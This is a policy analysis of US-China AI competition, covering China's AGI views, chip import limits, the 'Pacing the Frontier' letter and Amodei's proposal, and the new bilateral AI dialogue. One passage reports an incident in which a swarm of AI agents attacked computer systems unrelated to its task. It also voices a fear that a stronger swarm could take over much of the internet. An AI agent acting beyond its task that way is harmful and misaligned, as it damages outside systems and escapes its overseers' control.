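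Some official Chinese statements link AI to national power. Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed President Xi Jinping on AI, wrote in *People's Daily* in February 2025 that AI was moving from a weak form to a strong one, and described it as strategic high ground in the competition between great powers. In January 2025, the state-owned Bank of China announced about $140 billion of support for AI over five years. That money was also for robotics, new materials and low-altitude aircraft, so it is weak evidence of China's views on AGI in particular.

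### What each kind of evidence can reveal

National plans are good evidence of what a government wants its officials to do. China's local governments and ministries take their priorities from these documents, so if a plan omits AGI, they probably won't start a large AGI effort through ordinary channels. The plan could still leave out a secret effort, just as Soviet economic plans would have been a poor guide to Stalin's atomic programme.

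Speeches are weaker evidence because they have several audiences. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition", which could express a real preference or be meant to reassure foreigners. American speeches may instead overstate the rivalry, since a warning about China can help a company win a contract or avoid regulation. Founders are often more candid in interviews, but in both countries an ambitious goal helps them attract investors and talented staff.

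Spending is harder to fake. Brookings puts the planned AI spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $650 billion, an average of about $160 billion each. Alibaba's plan, the largest AI investment by a private Chinese company when it was announced, comes to about $17.5 billion a year. The difference shows how much more American companies are willing and able to risk, but not why, since they also expect to rent out their data centres and have far more cash than their Chinese rivals.

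How a country uses scarce chips may reveal more about whether its leaders believe advanced AI will be decisive. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several very large clusters, but scattered them among many small and underused ones. Suppose a government of believers would leave its chips scattered 30 per cent of the time, and a government of sceptics 90 per cent of the time. An observer who began with even odds should then put the chance that China's leaders are believers at 25 per cent. But if local rivalries and incompatible chips would prevent even believers from pooling their chips 70 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 44 per cent.

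After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, the Chinese government limited imports to help its own chip industry. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November 2026 that there had been few orders, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that expected a decisive breakthrough within two years would probably want every chip it could get, but one that expected it in fifteen might well prefer to build its own industry first. The import limits are therefore better evidence that Beijing does not expect a decisive breakthrough soon than that it does not expect one at all.

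The same test gives mixed results for Washington. A government convinced that AGI was both close and decisive would hardly have licensed the H200 for sale. The administration did tighten its controls on 16 November, including those on Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that officials in Beijing attribute this to divisions within the administration, not to a new view of AI.

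Much of the evidence about China is also getting old. After its debate in early 2025, ChinaTalk warned that the conclusions might not last and suggested watching for a sudden concentration of resources or a different tone in official statements. American expectations have changed a lot since then. In a November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project, a group of American forecasters, judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. Chinese officials can read the same forecasts and try the same models, and their private views may already have changed even if their published plans have not.

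China's leaders probably don't regard AGI as a prize that one country will soon win outright. Their plans and their handling of chips both suggest this, and their caution about chips involves a real sacrifice. There is much less evidence that they would remain sceptical if an American company seemed close to AGI.

### Calls to pace the frontier

Some of the Americans most convinced of AI's importance now want a way to slow it down. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government for ways to slow AI development if necessary (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). By late September the letter had more than 1,300 signatures, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

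Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives two reasons for a change of mind. The first is that progress had accelerated since about the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

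The proposal has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what other companies did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, provided each side could verify what the other was doing. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years would greatly reduce the danger.

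Amodei's offer to China came with conditions. He wanted any slowdown to preserve America's lead, and he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes the hostile official response. According to Alberto, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep the country out of global rule-making. As Sullivan said, Chinese officials tend to see such proposals as traps, and this one openly included the export controls they resent most.

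Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei, but Trump did not. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he gathered technology executives at the White House on 29 September and encouraged them to press ahead and regulate themselves. The executives signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal checks, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. The accord isn't a law and sets no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

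### Talks between the governments

According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to begin a dialogue on AI between their governments, and Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that several Chinese commentators argued Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was pulling ahead.

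The first discussion took place in September during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). That setting makes it easier to exchange limits on AI for concessions on chips or tariffs, but it also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had recommended that the two governments discuss chips separately, much as Gorbachev eventually negotiated over missiles separately from SDI.

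At their Washington summit later that month, the presidents agreed to a regular dialogue, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called it an "artificial intelligence" dialogue and wanted the United Nations to have the central role in global rules (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

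Trump has ordered the US government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, so an American official who says "Super Intelligence" may only be referring to a chatbot. The two names therefore may not reflect different beliefs.

Bessent expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the planned channel for reporting incidents or what would happen after a warning.

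When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). At the regional summit there, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. China's commerce ministry was meanwhile threatening to retaliate against the new chip rules.

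Neither the United States nor China joined the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six other countries and ten companies signed on 9 November. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed and that Google and Meta did not. The declaration promises outside testing "where appropriate" but contains no deadlines or common limits on risk.

The two governments have therefore made progress on accidents, misuse and military command, where they can cooperate without agreeing about AGI. They have not begun to negotiate a limit on development. Bessent said the understanding on military decisions had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies still needed to stay ahead.

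### Who leads and who fears the danger

American companies have the best models, though the size of their lead is uncertain. Graylin wrote in spring 2026 that it had shrunk from more than a year to two or three months. In December the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best public American ones. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated in October that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

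These comparisons may understate the lead, because they leave out models that companies use internally but haven't released. Some Chinese progress depends on *distillation*, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Brookings attributes only part of China's success to this. Even so, a follower that learns from its rival's public models could fall further behind if the rival stopped releasing them.

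The usual picture is therefore of an American believer leading a Chinese sceptic, which was the hardest case in the earlier calculations. But this picture assumes that both sides fear AI's dangers equally, and the public record suggests they do not. Xi regularly speaks of keeping AI under human control, and Chinese regulators made Baidu wait months for permission to release its chatbot publicly. Trump calls the technology "almost completely good", though he concedes that it has some bad elements.

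The table uses the earlier example, in which both sides would race without an agreement and the leader would win 70 per cent of the time. China, a sceptic, has a prize gap of 10 and puts the danger at 10. Each side's private cost is 1. China would gain 13 from an agreement that made the odds even and 11 from one that preserved the American lead.

| American view | Gain if the odds become even | Gain if America keeps its lead |
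|---|---|---|
| Prize gap 100, danger 10 | −9 | 11 |
| Prize gap 100, danger 1 | −18 | 2 |
| Prize gap 10, danger 1 | 0 | 2 |

The first row resembles Amodei's position, and as before, the sceptic could only just afford to pay for even odds. In the second row, the United States wants to win and doubts the danger, so it would ask for 18, and no payment could satisfy both sides. The third row is closer to Krishnan's view, and a token payment would be enough. The debate inside the American government could therefore matter more to a deal than what China believes.

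An agreement that preserved the lead would benefit both sides in every row, which supports Amodei's insistence on preserving it. Tighter export controls complicate this result. Suppose they would reduce the value China gets from ordinary uses of AI by 12 and lower its chance of coming first by 10 percentage points, which it values at 1. If Washington imposed them only as part of the agreement, China would lose 13 and gain 11 by signing, so it would refuse. If Washington were going to impose them anyway, China would lose the 13 whether or not it signed, so it would still gain 11 by signing.

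After the November rules, the second case looks more realistic. China may still refuse to discuss a slowdown, since that is one of the few ways it can press for better access to chips.

### Whether to persuade China

If Americans who want an agreement first convinced China that AGI is decisive, China would concede more in exchange for even odds but would also have more reason to break the agreement afterwards, as in the earlier examples. An agreement that preserved the American lead, which is the kind Amodei wants, would be no more attractive to China than before, so convincing China would only give it more reason to break such an agreement.

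Persuading China of the danger would again work better. Suppose new evidence raised China's prize gap from 10 to 100 and its estimate of the danger from 10 to 20, and accelerating alone would raise its chance of coming first by 20 percentage points. China would still lose 1 by cheating. An American negotiator would do well to talk about incidents like the one at Hugging Face and say as little as possible about dominance.

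American politicians and companies can't easily follow that advice, because they make their case for racing in public. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan appeared. A Chinese participant there said that its opening line, about a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.
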